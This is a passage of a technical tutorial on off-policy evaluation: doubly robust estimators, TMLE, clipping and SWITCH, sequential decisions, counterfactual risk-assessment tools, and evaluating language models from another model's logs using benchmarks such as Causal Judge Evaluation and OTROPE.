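The correction term can push an estimate outside the possible range. A contribution of −3.6 to a success rate is harmless in a log of a thousand cases, but a few like it in a small log could make the estimated rate negative. *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation*, which Mark van der Laan and Daniel Rubin introduced in its general form in 2006, prevents this by correcting the predictions instead of the final average. For success-or-failure outcomes, the analyst adjusts the outcome model's predictions by fitting a logistic regression with one new coefficient, which shifts each prediction by an amount that depends on its inverse propensity. Fitting that coefficient by maximum likelihood makes the weighted errors sum to zero, so the correction term is also zero. The average of the adjusted predictions is therefore a doubly robust estimate, and it always lies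 between 0 and 1. In the router example, with correct propensities and a starting prediction of 0.58 for every request, the adjustment raises the predictions to about 0.77 for easy requests and 0.63 for hard ones. Both are still wrong, since the true rates are 0.9 and 0.5, but their average of 0.70 is correct. Kennedy notes that in large samples the method is equivalent to adding the correction term at the end, and that the argument for it is better behaviour in small samples.

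## Evaluating a new decision rule from logged decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating a target policy's value from decisions that a different policy made. It is simplest in a *contextual bandit*, a setting where each decision has no effect on the cases that come later. For example, the story a portal picks for one visitor doesn't affect who arrives next. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) describes the doubly robust estimator as a natural default in this setting and a strong choice for screening policies before deployment.

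### What to record and how to use it

For each decision, a usable log records the context, the action, the outcome, and the probability with which the logging policy chose that action. Operators are most likely to omit the probability, which can be hard to reconstruct later. Dudík and colleagues use "perfect logging" to mean that the log contains the exact probabilities. They warn that engineering constraints in web search and advertising often make the recorded probabilities slightly wrong.

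If the logged probabilities are exact and there is overlap, the correction term removes the outcome model's bias, as long as the evaluator fitted the model on other data. A bad model widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate, so the evaluator doesn't have to show that the model describes how users behave.

Almost any regression can serve as an outcome model, provided it can predict the outcome of each action the target policy might take. The rest of the procedure, from cross-fitting to the confidence interval, is the same whichever regression is used.

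A doubly robust estimate can be imprecise even when the logging probabilities are known exactly. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes how the services marketplace Thumbtack evaluates push notification policies, mainly with the doubly robust estimator, on a log from a nearly uniform randomized test of five messages. A policy that always picks one particular message for a given user agrees with that log only about one time in five. The other four-fifths of the log supplies predictions but no observed errors to correct them, and the resulting noise can be far larger than any improvement the company could plausibly expect. In the paper, a carelessly computed bootstrap interval made every candidate policy look significantly better when none was.

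The choice of outcome can do even more damage. Thumbtack cares about purchases that show up weeks later, so its engineers train on a faster signal. Lee and colleagues simulated a fast signal that had a correlation of 0.77 with the real outcome across users, but the worst message raised the signal the most. The policy that maximized the signal did 50 per cent worse on the real outcome than choosing at random. In such a case, even a perfectly accurate doubly robust estimate of the fast signal could lead engineers to choose the wrong policy.

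### Tests with a known answer

Testing an evaluation method requires data where the policy's true value is known. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) used ordinary classification datasets, which give the correct label for every example. They treated a classifier as a policy whose action is the label it assigns. They trained a classifier on half of each dataset and calculated its true error rate on the other half. To simulate a log, they drew a label uniformly at random for each example in that second half and revealed only whether the label was wrong. They repeated this simulation 500 times and estimated the classifier's error rate from each log. The outcome model was a linear regression for each label, fitted on the training half.

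| Dataset | Examples | Labels | IPW | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 214 | 6 | 0.194 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| Ecoli | 336 | 8 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.101 |
| Vehicle | 846 | 4 | 0.062 | 0.281 | 0.058 |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 10 | 0.099 | 0.193 | 0.076 |
| Page-blocks | 5,473 | 5 | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| Optdigits | 5,620 | 10 | 0.023 | 0.175 | 0.023 |
| Satimage | 6,435 | 6 | 0.021 | 0.174 | 0.019 |
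| Pendigits | 10,992 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.208 | 0.016 |
| Letter | 20,000 | 26 | 0.049 | 0.213 | 0.030 |

The last three columns give the root mean squared error of the estimated error rate. The direct method's error is all bias, because its model was fitted on the training half and so gave the same estimate in all 500 runs. A longer log would not have reduced that error. The direct method still beat IPW on the two smallest datasets, where IPW's noise was larger than the direct method's bias. The doubly robust estimator had a lower error than IPW on seven datasets, the same error on one and a slightly higher error on one. Since the propensities were exact, its gain over IPW came entirely from lower variance, even though the linear model was poor enough to give the direct method a large bias.

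A second test used data on about 3.9 million browser users, who visited an internet portal 23.8 times each on average. The test hid some of the visit counts with known probabilities and estimated the average from the rest. The doubly robust estimator's error was on average 13.6 per cent lower than IPW's, a modest gain equivalent to making the log about a third longer.

The difference between IPW and doubly robust estimation was larger when the estimates were used to train a new classifier. Training needs a loss for every label, including those never tried in the log. IPW fills in zero for the untried labels, while the doubly robust version fills in the outcome model's prediction. On Optdigits, a set of handwritten digits, one learning algorithm had an error rate of 64 per cent using IPW and 9 per cent using the doubly robust losses. On Page-blocks, the same algorithm's error rate fell only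 from 8.9 to 8.3 per cent.

These logs were simulated, so the propensities were correct by construction. In their later paper, Dudík and colleagues added a test on a real log from a search engine that had randomized whether a web link, a news item or a film listing appeared first. The score was +1 for a click on the top result, −1 for a click further down and 0 otherwise. They fitted the outcome model on a million page views and used another 200,000 to estimate the value of the logging policy, which they could check against its actual average score. The direct method's estimate was 21 per cent too high, the IPW estimate 0.5 per cent too low and the doubly robust estimate 2.6 per cent too low. The doubly robust error is about two standard errors, and Dudík and colleagues suspect that the recorded probabilities were slightly wrong.

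### Logs from a system that was still learning

Many logging policies change over time. A recommender that is learning which articles people like will show the unpopular ones less and less, so the propensity of the same action in the same context falls. The operator therefore has to record the propensity at the time of each decision.

In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021) simulated a learning system that assigned five treatments over 1,000 rounds, then estimated the value of always giving the treatment that was best for 60 per cent of people. The direct method's estimate was too low. If a treatment's early results are poor by chance, the system stops trying it, so its average stays too low. The system keeps using a treatment whose early results are good by chance, and the additional data correct its average.

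The doubly robust estimator, with its outcome model fitted at each round only to earlier rounds, stayed unbiased. But its variance was very high, because the system had almost stopped giving the treatment to the other 40 per cent of people, and the few late cases carried enormous weights. Zhan and colleagues estimate how noisy each round's contribution will be from the propensities in force at the time, and give noisier rounds less weight in the average. Weighting each round by the inverse of its estimated variance gives the most precise estimate. Using the inverse of the variance's square root is less precise, but under stated conditions it yields a valid confidence interval.

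### Accepting some bias to reduce variance

Large weights are a problem even if the logging policy never changes. An evaluator can limit them in several ways, most of which introduce bias. To see how much bias in the router example, suppose again that the router sent only 2 per cent of easy requests to model B, each with a weight of 50, and that it recorded its probabilities. The outcome model is the one whose predictions are 0.05 too low for both easy and hard requests.

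*Normalising* means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of cases. The two are equal on average, but if a log happens to contain too many cases with large weights, both the weighted total and the divisor go up, so much of the resulting error cancels. The estimate also stays within the range of the observed outcomes. Normalised IPW has a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

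*Clipping* replaces every weight above a cap $\tau$ with $\tau$. For a target policy that always picks one action, this means raising very small propensities to a floor. Clipping shrinks IPW's estimate toward zero because the clipped cases no longer represent all the cases like them. In a doubly robust estimator, the clipped cases still correct part of the prediction error, so only the uncorrected part remains as bias.

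*SWITCH*, which Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, introduced, goes further and relies on the outcome model alone wherever the weight exceeds $\tau$. Elsewhere it uses IPW or, in the version called SWITCH-DR, the doubly robust estimator. If SWITCH-DR uses the same outcome model throughout, it becomes

$$\hat V_{\text{SWITCH-DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat m(x_i,a)+w_i\,\mathbf{1}(w_i\le\tau)\bigl(y_i-\hat m(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

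where $w_i$ is the importance weight and $\mathbf{1}(w_i\le\tau)$ equals 1 if the weight is at most $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. A threshold of zero gives the direct method, and a very high one gives the ordinary doubly robust estimator.

With 1,000 requests and $\tau=10$, the estimators for the always-B policy compare as follows. The true value is 0.70.

| Estimator | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
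|---|---|---|---|
| IPW | 0 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| IPW, normalised | about 0 | about 0.06 | about 0.06 |
| IPW, clipped | −0.36 | 0.033 | 0.36 |
| Direct method | −0.05 | 0.006 | 0.050 |
| Doubly robust | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Doubly robust, clipped | −0.02 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| SWITCH-DR | −0.025 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

Clipping makes IPW much less accurate here, but it halves the doubly robust estimator's error because the outcome model is off by only 0.05. With the constant prediction of 0.58, clipping would leave a bias of −0.13, and the evaluator would do better to keep the full weights. Clipping also becomes less worthwhile as the log grows, because the standard error shrinks while the bias remains. An ordinary confidence interval around a clipped estimate doesn't account for that bias.

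Choosing the threshold is therefore the difficult part. Wang and colleagues pick the $\tau$ that minimises the sum of the estimated variance and a worst-case squared bias, which assumes that the outcome model is as wrong as it could be wherever the estimator would rely on it alone. In the example, half of the target policy's decisions have a weight of 50, so switching them could cause a bias of up to 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. The doubly robust estimator's variance is only 0.0025, so the rule would not switch, even though switching would have cut the actual error by about 40 per cent. It would be more likely to switch if only, say, 1 per cent of decisions had large weights.

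Wang and colleagues prove that when contexts rarely repeat and nothing guarantees that a model can learn the outcomes, no estimator can beat IPW's worst-case error by more than a constant factor. Any larger gain requires an outcome model that happens to be accurate. In experiments on ten classification datasets, with and without random noise added to the outcomes, SWITCH-DR with the automatic threshold did better overall than IPW, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator. It helped most where the direct method was already fairly accurate, and performed about as well as the doubly robust estimator where the direct method was poor.

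### Sequences of decisions

Dialogue systems and treatment plans involve several decisions in a row, and each decision affects the circumstances of the next. IPW can handle this by multiplying the weights from all the steps, but the product soon becomes unmanageably large. If the logging policy picks one of two actions at random for ten steps, only one log in 1,024 follows a given target policy throughout, and it has a weight of 1,024.

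Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the doubly robust estimator by treating each step as a one-step decision whose outcome is the reward now plus the estimated value of everything that follows. The evaluator first fits a model of the *action value* $\hat q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the target policy from then on. Averaging it over the target policy's actions gives the value of the situation, $\hat v(s)$. The estimate for one logged sequence then runs backwards from the last step:

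$$\hat D_t=\hat v(s_t)+w_t\bigl(y_t+\gamma\hat D_{t+1}-\hat q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)$$

Here $w_t$ is the importance weight for step $t$ alone, $y_t$ is the reward at that step, and $\gamma$, which can be 1, is the discount on later rewards. After the last step, $\hat D$ is zero. The estimate for the sequence is $\hat D_1$, and the evaluator averages it over all logged sequences.

Suppose a coding service writes a plan and then the code, and picks model A or B for each step. It used B for half of the planning steps and, independently, for a quarter of the coding steps. The target policy uses B for both, so the weight is 2 for a planning step done by B, 4 for a coding step done by B, and 0 for any step done by A. The reward is 1 if the finished code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. When B does both steps, the code passes 70 per cent of the time. The evaluator's model underestimates this rate, predicting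 0.5 before the plan and 0.6 after B writes the plan.

Take a task on which B did both steps and the code passed. The calculation starts with the coding step:

$$\hat D_2=0.6+4\,(1+0-0.6)=2.2$$

The planning step earned no reward of its own, so its outcome is 0 plus the estimate just obtained:

$$\hat D_1=0.5+2\,(0+2.2-0.5)=3.9$$

If the code had failed, $\hat D_2$ would be −1.8 and $\hat D_1$ would be −4.1. In a log of 800 tasks that matched the probabilities exactly, the contributions would be as follows.

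| What happened | Tasks | IPW | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planned | 400 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B planned, A coded | 300 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B did both, code passed | 70 | 8 | 3.9 |
| B did both, code failed | 30 | 0 | −4.1 |

Both columns average to 0.70, the true value, although both predictions were wrong. The standard deviation is 2.26 for IPW and 1.33 for the doubly robust estimator. Part of the improvement comes from the 300 tasks that B planned and A coded. IPW counts them as zero, while the recursion compares the prediction made before the plan with the one made after it and corrects for the difference.

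Better predictions would hardly reduce the standard deviation. It would still be 1.30 if both predictions were exactly 0.7, because B does both steps in only one logged task in eight. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can beat this limit if the evaluator assumes nothing about how different histories resemble one another. An evaluator who wants more precision from a long sequence has to add assumptions or accept some bias.

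They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The logging policy chose among three actions at random for 100 steps, and the evaluator had 5,000 such runs. Runs used to fit the action values could not also be used for the correction, so the error was lowest when neither step got nearly all the data. With a good split, the doubly robust estimator beat IPW for all four target policies, even when IPW used all 5,000 runs with normalised weights. In a second problem, sailing on a grid, normalised IPW did as well as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four target policies.

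Jiang and Li also used the estimates to decide when to replace the random policy in Mountain Car. They adopted a new policy only if the lower end of its confidence interval was above the current policy's value. This rule found much better policies with doubly robust estimates than with IPW, because IPW's intervals were too wide for any policy that differed much from random behaviour to pass. They then repeated the test with candidates deliberately trained to be bad. With 5,000 runs, the doubly robust version was at least as good as IPW at rejecting them.

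### Risk-assessment tools

Child welfare agencies, courts and hospitals use software that scores how likely a case is to end badly. The score is meant to predict what would happen if staff did nothing, but the data include that outcome only for cases in which they did nothing. Deploying a tool adds to the problem. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) notes that a defendant whom a tool labels high-risk may be less likely to be released before trial, and if the defendant is detained, the court never learns whether the label was right.

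Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, apply doubly robust estimation to this problem. They treat "no intervention" as the target policy and compute each case's doubly robust contribution $\hat\psi_i$, which includes a correction only where staff did not intervene. They then substitute these contributions for the missing outcomes in ordinary measures of accuracy. For example, a tool's recall is the share of bad outcomes that it flagged in advance, so they estimate it by dividing the sum of $\hat\psi_i$ over flagged cases by the sum over all cases.

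A simulation with 100,000 cases compared two ways of building a tool. The standard method trains the tool on the outcomes of all past cases, including those in which an intervention reduced the risk. The alternative uses only cases without an intervention. In the simulation, 40 per cent of cases would have ended badly without an intervention, but only 17 per cent did so in the recorded data. The standard tool looked better when judged by the recorded outcomes, but the alternative was better according to the simulated truth. The doubly robust evaluation came closest to that truth.

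Coston and colleagues then studied more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and the outcome was whether someone reported the family again within six months. The study compared the standard tool with the alternative in three ways. The standard tool looked better on the recorded outcomes, the two tied on the calls that staff had not investigated, and the alternative looked better on the doubly robust estimates.

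These results can't be checked directly because nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. As an indirect check, Coston and colleagues looked at children whom the county later placed outside their homes, presumably among the most serious cases. If each tool flagged half of all calls, the alternative tool would flag 73 per cent of these children and the standard tool a little over half. This supports the doubly robust result, although removal from the home is a different outcome from a second report.

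The conditions are harder to meet here than in a randomized log. Human screeners made the decisions and no one recorded a probability, so the evaluator has to estimate the propensities, and protection against bias again depends on the two models. The evaluator must also assume that the more than 1,000 recorded features capture everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the outcome. Coston and colleagues call this assumption untestable but possibly reasonable, since the features cover most of what screeners see. There is no overlap for calls that staff would always investigate, and Coston and colleagues propose leaving these calls out because a score would not change those decisions.

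The choice of outcomes also affects judgements about fairness. In the simulation, the alternative tool originally had an average false negative rate of 0.50 in each of two groups. Coston and colleagues applied a common adjustment that equalizes error rates on the recorded outcomes, and the true false negative rates rose to 0.58 for one group and 0.64 for the other. The second group had received fewer interventions in the past, so the adjustment made an existing disadvantage worse. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* instead adjusts a tool using doubly robust estimates of the error rates that would occur without an intervention. In its simulations, the remaining unfairness shrank toward the permitted level at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

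### Language models as a source of missing outcomes

If the log contains almost no examples of what the target policy would do, reweighting can't help much, and the evaluator needs information from elsewhere. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) used language models to supply it, working with hospital records of patients who had received potassium or sodium through a drip. For each patient, they gave a language model the medical details and a dose the patient had not received, and the model predicted the blood level that would have followed. A fixed formula turned the prediction into a score that was highest when the predicted level was in the normal range.

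They added these invented outcomes to the real ones, fitted a linear regression to the combined data, and used the direct method. To test this, they treated one group of patients as the log and another as the target, then compared the estimate with the target group's actual average score. When the logged patients had received low doses and the target patients high ones, adding invented outcomes reduced the root mean squared error by up to 83 per cent for potassium and 49 per cent for sodium. When they split patients by sex, the error was already close to zero without the invented outcomes because the two groups had received similar doses. The benefit levelled off after about 700 invented outcomes for potassium and 500 for sodium, and combining two language models did no better than using the best one alone.

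*APRIL* uses the direct method, which has no correction term. Mandyam and colleagues chose it because they would have had to estimate the propensities from limited data, and they wanted to avoid bias from getting them wrong. Without a correction term, any systematic error in the language model's predictions can pass straight into the estimate. They checked the predictions against real blood levels, but only for doses that patients in the log had received. A doubly robust version would have much the same problem with high doses, because its correction also depends on real outcomes at those doses, and the log has very few.

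## Evaluating a language model from another model's logs

Suppose a company has a log of rated responses from its current language model and wants to know how a new model would score. The doubly robust formula still applies, but the action is a whole response instead of a choice between two models or five messages. When responses run to a few hundred words, the importance weights usually become so unequal that the correction term stops being useful.

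### The weight of a whole response

A language model writes a response one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of these probabilities, so the importance weight of a logged response with $T$ tokens is also a product:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}=\exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}\right)$$

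Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $a_{<t}$ is everything before it. To compute the weight, the evaluator feeds the logged text through both models and records the probability each assigns to each logged token. This is called *teacher forcing*.

Small differences between the models add up. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two models typically differ by about 10 per cent in the probability they give a token. If the log-ratios are independent, their sum has a variance of $s^2=0.01\,T$. Suppose also that the weights are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, and that they average one, as exact weights must. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the precision of the weighted sample:

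$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx n\,\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}=n\,e^{-s^2}$$

| Tokens | Effective sample size | Median weight | Logged responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 0.78 | 660 |
| 200 | 13.5% | 0.37 | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.08 | 59,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.007 | 8.8 million |

The last column shows the number of logged responses needed to give the correction term a standard error of 0.01, if the outcome model's errors had a typical size of 0.2 and were unrelated to the weights. Halving those errors would reduce the number, but the evaluator would still need 2.2 million responses of 1,000 tokens each.

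The problem may not show up in a log of ordinary size. At 1,000 tokens, about one response in 1,300 carries half of the total weight, and a log of a few hundred responses will often contain none of these. The correction term is then close to zero, so the doubly robust estimate is nearly the same as the direct method's estimate, with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. *OTROPE* proves for finite samples that if the average weight is very likely to be near zero and the direct method is wrong, the doubly robust estimate is wrong by almost as much. The rare logs that contain a huge weight give the estimator a very high variance.

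The evaluator often can't compute the weights. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer teacher forcing for their chat models in late 2025. When the probabilities are available, the evaluator can check whether the weights average one. *Advantage Matching* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, reports that the average whole-response weight drifted away from one during training, and treats this as a sign of mismatch between the model and the system that generated its training responses. The check is ambiguous for long responses, because if a log happens to lack the rare large weights, the rest will average less than one even if every probability is exact.

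Evaluators can avoid the problem by defining the action more coarsely. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats the action at each turn as a choice of tool and conversational style. The evaluators estimated the propensities of these choices with classifiers and used augmented IPW to estimate user satisfaction. At most 0.29 per cent of the weights exceeded the cap of 50. An evaluation like this can compare rules for choosing tools and styles, but it can't compare two models that make the same choices and word their replies differently.

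### A benchmark with five policies

*Causal Judge Evaluation* tests whole-response weights on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous language models. Five policies answered every prompt. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The four target policies were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and an "unhelpful" policy instructed to confuse and mislead the user.

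GPT-5 scored every response, and its average score for a policy served as that policy's true value. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much. The estimators could use all of the judge's scores and between 5 and 100 per cent of GPT-5's. The researchers tested 13 estimators at five of these percentages and five sample sizes, repeating each combination 50 times, for 16,250 runs in total. Both models come from OpenAI and received the same scoring instructions, so the judge's scores are probably easier to convert into GPT-5's than into real users' ratings.

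The table gives averages over all settings for seven of the estimators. All seven used the labelled responses to convert the judge's scores to GPT-5's scale. In the versions that adjust for length, this conversion also depends on the length of the response.

| Estimator | Fresh responses from the target? | Pairs of policies in the right order | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPW, normalised raw weights | No | 38.3% | 0.160 |
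| IPW, stabilised weights | No | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | Yes | 78.3% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | Yes | 90.9% | 0.022 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights, adjusting for length | Yes | 94.1% | 0.026 |
| Direct method | Yes | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Direct method, adjusting for length | Yes | 94.4% | 0.026 |

Guessing would put half of the pairs in the right order, so IPW was no better than chance. The researchers had expected stabilised weights to solve this. Their stabilisation procedure makes each weight depend only on the judge's score, so responses with similar scores get similar weights. It raised the effective sample size from under 1 per cent to over 80 per cent for the three targets that differed from the logging policy, but the ranking stayed near chance.

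A high effective sample size means the weights are nearly equal, so weighting barely changes the average. For the new system prompt, the stabilised effective sample size was 95 per cent, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.23 for the weights. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the weighted average can't differ from the plain average of the logged outcomes by more than about 0.05. The estimates for the different targets therefore stay fairly close to the logging policy's score. This also explains the low error in the table, which leaves out the unhelpful policy. The remaining policies were similar in quality, so an estimator could get close to all of their values without identifying the best one.

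### The coverage bound

The researchers explain the failure of IPW with a lower bound on its standard error. They first define a set of responses that are typical of the target policy. A response is in the set if its average log-probability per token, according to the target, is higher than that of the lowest tenth of the target's own responses. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the target's responses in this set, which is 0.9 by construction, and $\beta$ the share of logged responses in it. Then

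$$\text{standard error}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\times\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta}\times\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any single response in the set, and $\chi^2$ measures how uneven the weights are within the set. It is zero if they are all equal.

The bound follows from the average squared weight. A share $\beta$ of the log has to represent a share $\alpha$ of the target's responses, so the weights in the set average $\alpha/\beta$ and their squares average at least $(\alpha/\beta)^2$. Since only a share $\beta$ of the log is in the set, the set adds at least $\beta(\alpha/\beta)^2=\alpha^2/\beta$ to the average squared weight of the whole log. Uneven weights multiply this by $1+\chi^2$. The squared weights multiply the outcome's variance, which is at least $\sigma^2$. Dividing this product by $n$ and taking the square root gives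 the bound.

| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | Logged responses typical of the target ($\beta$) | Coverage factor ($\alpha/\sqrt\beta$) | Reported inflation of the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 79.6% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Same model, new system prompt | 0.6% | 49.4% | 1.3 | 60.5 |
| Larger Llama | 0.7% | 19.0% | 2.1 | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 25.6% | 1.8 | 37.6 |

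Nearly all of the inflation in the standard error comes from uneven weights among the responses that are typical of the target. The researchers blame low coverage, but by their formula it at most doubles the standard error here. They advise against relying on logs when $\beta$ is below 0.70, a threshold that only the reseeded model passed. The advice not to use these logs still seems right, but $\beta$ alone is a poor guide to the size of the inflation. Of the three targets that really differed from the logging policy, the new system prompt had both the best coverage and the largest inflation.

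Some of the unevenness in the weights came from errors in the probabilities. The reseeded model was identical to the logging policy, so its weights should all have equalled one and its effective sample size should have been 100 per cent, but it was 26 per cent. The researchers suspect rounding and inconsistent behaviour by the service hosting the models. They can't say how much of the failure was due to these errors.

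A simulation with exact probabilities used sequences of 25 to 400 tokens. When the two policies differed by a medium or large amount, $\beta$ fell from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400, and IPW's error grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The direct method, with fresh samples from the target, had an error of about 0.01 at every length. However, only the first token affected the outcome in this simulation. An evaluator who knew that could have used only the first token's ratio, and sequence length would not have mattered. Whole-response weights are noisy largely because they correct for every difference in wording, including differences that don't affect the outcome.

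### Running the target model

Classical off-policy evaluation assumes that the evaluator can't run the target policy, for example because doing so would mean assigning treatments to real patients. With a language model, the evaluator can usually generate the target's responses to stored prompts and lacks only their true scores. The judge can score these responses, so the direct method doesn't require overlap between the target and the model that produced the logs.

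In the benchmark, the direct method ranked 94.4 per cent of pairs correctly and the doubly robust version 94.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that the weighted log added noise instead of information. Their correction term would normally contain the true outcome minus the prediction. Here, the judge's score after a conversion fitted to all the labels replaced the true outcome, and the prediction was the same score after a conversion fitted to only some of them. These two numbers are almost the same, so the term had little to correct. With raw weights, it still lowered accuracy to 78.3 per cent. A correction based on GPT-5's actual scores would have contained more information, but the same unstable weights would have multiplied it.

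Without a useful correction term, the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the conversion from judge scores to true scores, learned on the logging policy's responses, also holds for the target's. It might not, for instance if the judge overrates long answers and the target writes longer ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes an audit to test this. The evaluator obtains true labels for a small sample of the target's own responses, perhaps 50 to 200, and subtracts the converted judge score from each label. If the average of these residuals differs significantly from zero, the target's estimated value is biased.

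Three of the four targets passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that the judge had greatly overrated the policy's misleading answers. If a policy fails, the researchers recommend refitting the conversion with labels from that policy before reporting a value for it. In a second experiment, GPT-4o mini judged its own code on programming problems where unit tests supplied the true outcome. The average residual was −0.065, so it overrated its code by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

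A policy that passes the audit may still have a biased estimate. With 100 labels and residuals that have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.02, and a test at the usual 5 per cent level would miss a shift of 0.04 about half the time. That could be larger than the difference between two good models. The audit also checks only the average, so overrated answers on one topic can cancel out underrated answers on another. (The same labels can be used to correct the estimate, and they need no likelihood ratios because they come from the target's own responses. The next section covers this approach.)

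### Matching responses by meaning

Sometimes the only human labels are for an older model's responses. To evaluate a new model with them, the evaluator still has to reweight the responses, but can do so without working token by token. *OTROPE* reweights the old responses by how close they are in meaning to the new ones. The evaluator has $n$ labelled responses from the logging policy and generates $N$ unlabelled ones from the target policy. A group of small language models predicts the human label for each response in both sets, and an embedding maps each prompt and response to a vector.

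The weights come from *optimal transport*, the cheapest way of moving one set of points onto another, where the cost depends on how much is moved and how far. Each target response gets a mass of $1/N$, and the method looks for the weights on the labelled responses that make the total cost as small as possible. Since the weights are free to vary, the cheapest solution matches each target response to the nearest labelled one. The weight $w_i$ of a labelled response is then the share of target responses that are closest to it. In practice, a smoothing parameter spreads each target response's mass over several nearby labelled ones. The estimate is

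$$\hat V_{\text{OTROPE}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat m(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\bigl(y_i-\hat m(z_i)\bigr)$$

where $z_i$ is a labelled prompt and response, $\tilde z_j$ is one from the target, and $\hat m$ is the predicted label.

Suppose three labelled responses have prediction errors of +0.2, 0 and −0.1. If they are the nearest neighbours of 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the target's responses, the correction is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.1 = +0.11. An unweighted average of the errors would be about +0.03.

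The method relies on two main assumptions. First, the labelled responses must cover the parts of the embedding space where the target model's responses fall. This form of overlap is easier to achieve than overlap in exact wording, since two models can express the same idea differently. Second, the prediction error must change smoothly across the space, so that nearby responses have similar errors. This may fail when a small edit matters a great deal, such as changing one digit, which can make a correct answer wrong while hardly moving its embedding. If the predictor misses the change, the two neighbouring responses will have very different errors.

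The paper proves that the estimate converges to the truth under these assumptions even if the predictor stays wrong, and that it converges with any nonnegative weights that sum to one if the predictor's largest error shrinks to zero. The estimate is doubly robust in the sense that either set of assumptions makes it consistent, but this guarantee is weaker than the usual one because good weights are not enough if the predictor's errors are not smooth. The matching error shrinks slowly. Part of it falls like $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $d_0$ is the number of dimensions that the embeddings effectively occupy. With ten dimensions, halving that part requires about a thousand times as many labels. The theorems don't provide a confidence interval.

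The experiments used human preferences from Chatbot Arena and from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The policy value was the share of comparisons that the target model won against a pool of other models. The table shows the average absolute error over ten repetitions, with a weighted combination of small models as the predictor.

| Target policy | Doubly robust, estimated weights | Unweighted correction | *OTROPE* |
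|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.010 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.103 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet mixed with human responses | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.071 |

A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had errors between 0.15 and 0.23 when used as the only judge. Both parts of the estimator mattered. For the mixed policy, the error was 0.256 without the correction term and 0.258 without the predictor.

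The comparison with the ordinary doubly robust estimator is less conclusive. Token probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers estimated that estimator's weights with a classifier, and its performance with exact weights is unknown. When they replaced the embeddings with word counts, the ordinary estimator's error for GPT-4 fell to 0.023, compared with 0.013 for *OTROPE*, and the two tied at 0.006 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *OTROPE*'s results had a standard deviation of 0.077 across repetitions, far larger than its advantage of 0.022. An error of 0.10 in a win rate is too large to separate closely matched models.

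### Logs in which users chose the model

Matching responses by meaning can't remove the bias described earlier, where people who like concise prose choose a concise model and rate it generously. The bias remains even if only identical texts are compared, because the logged ratings still come from people who chose the concise model.

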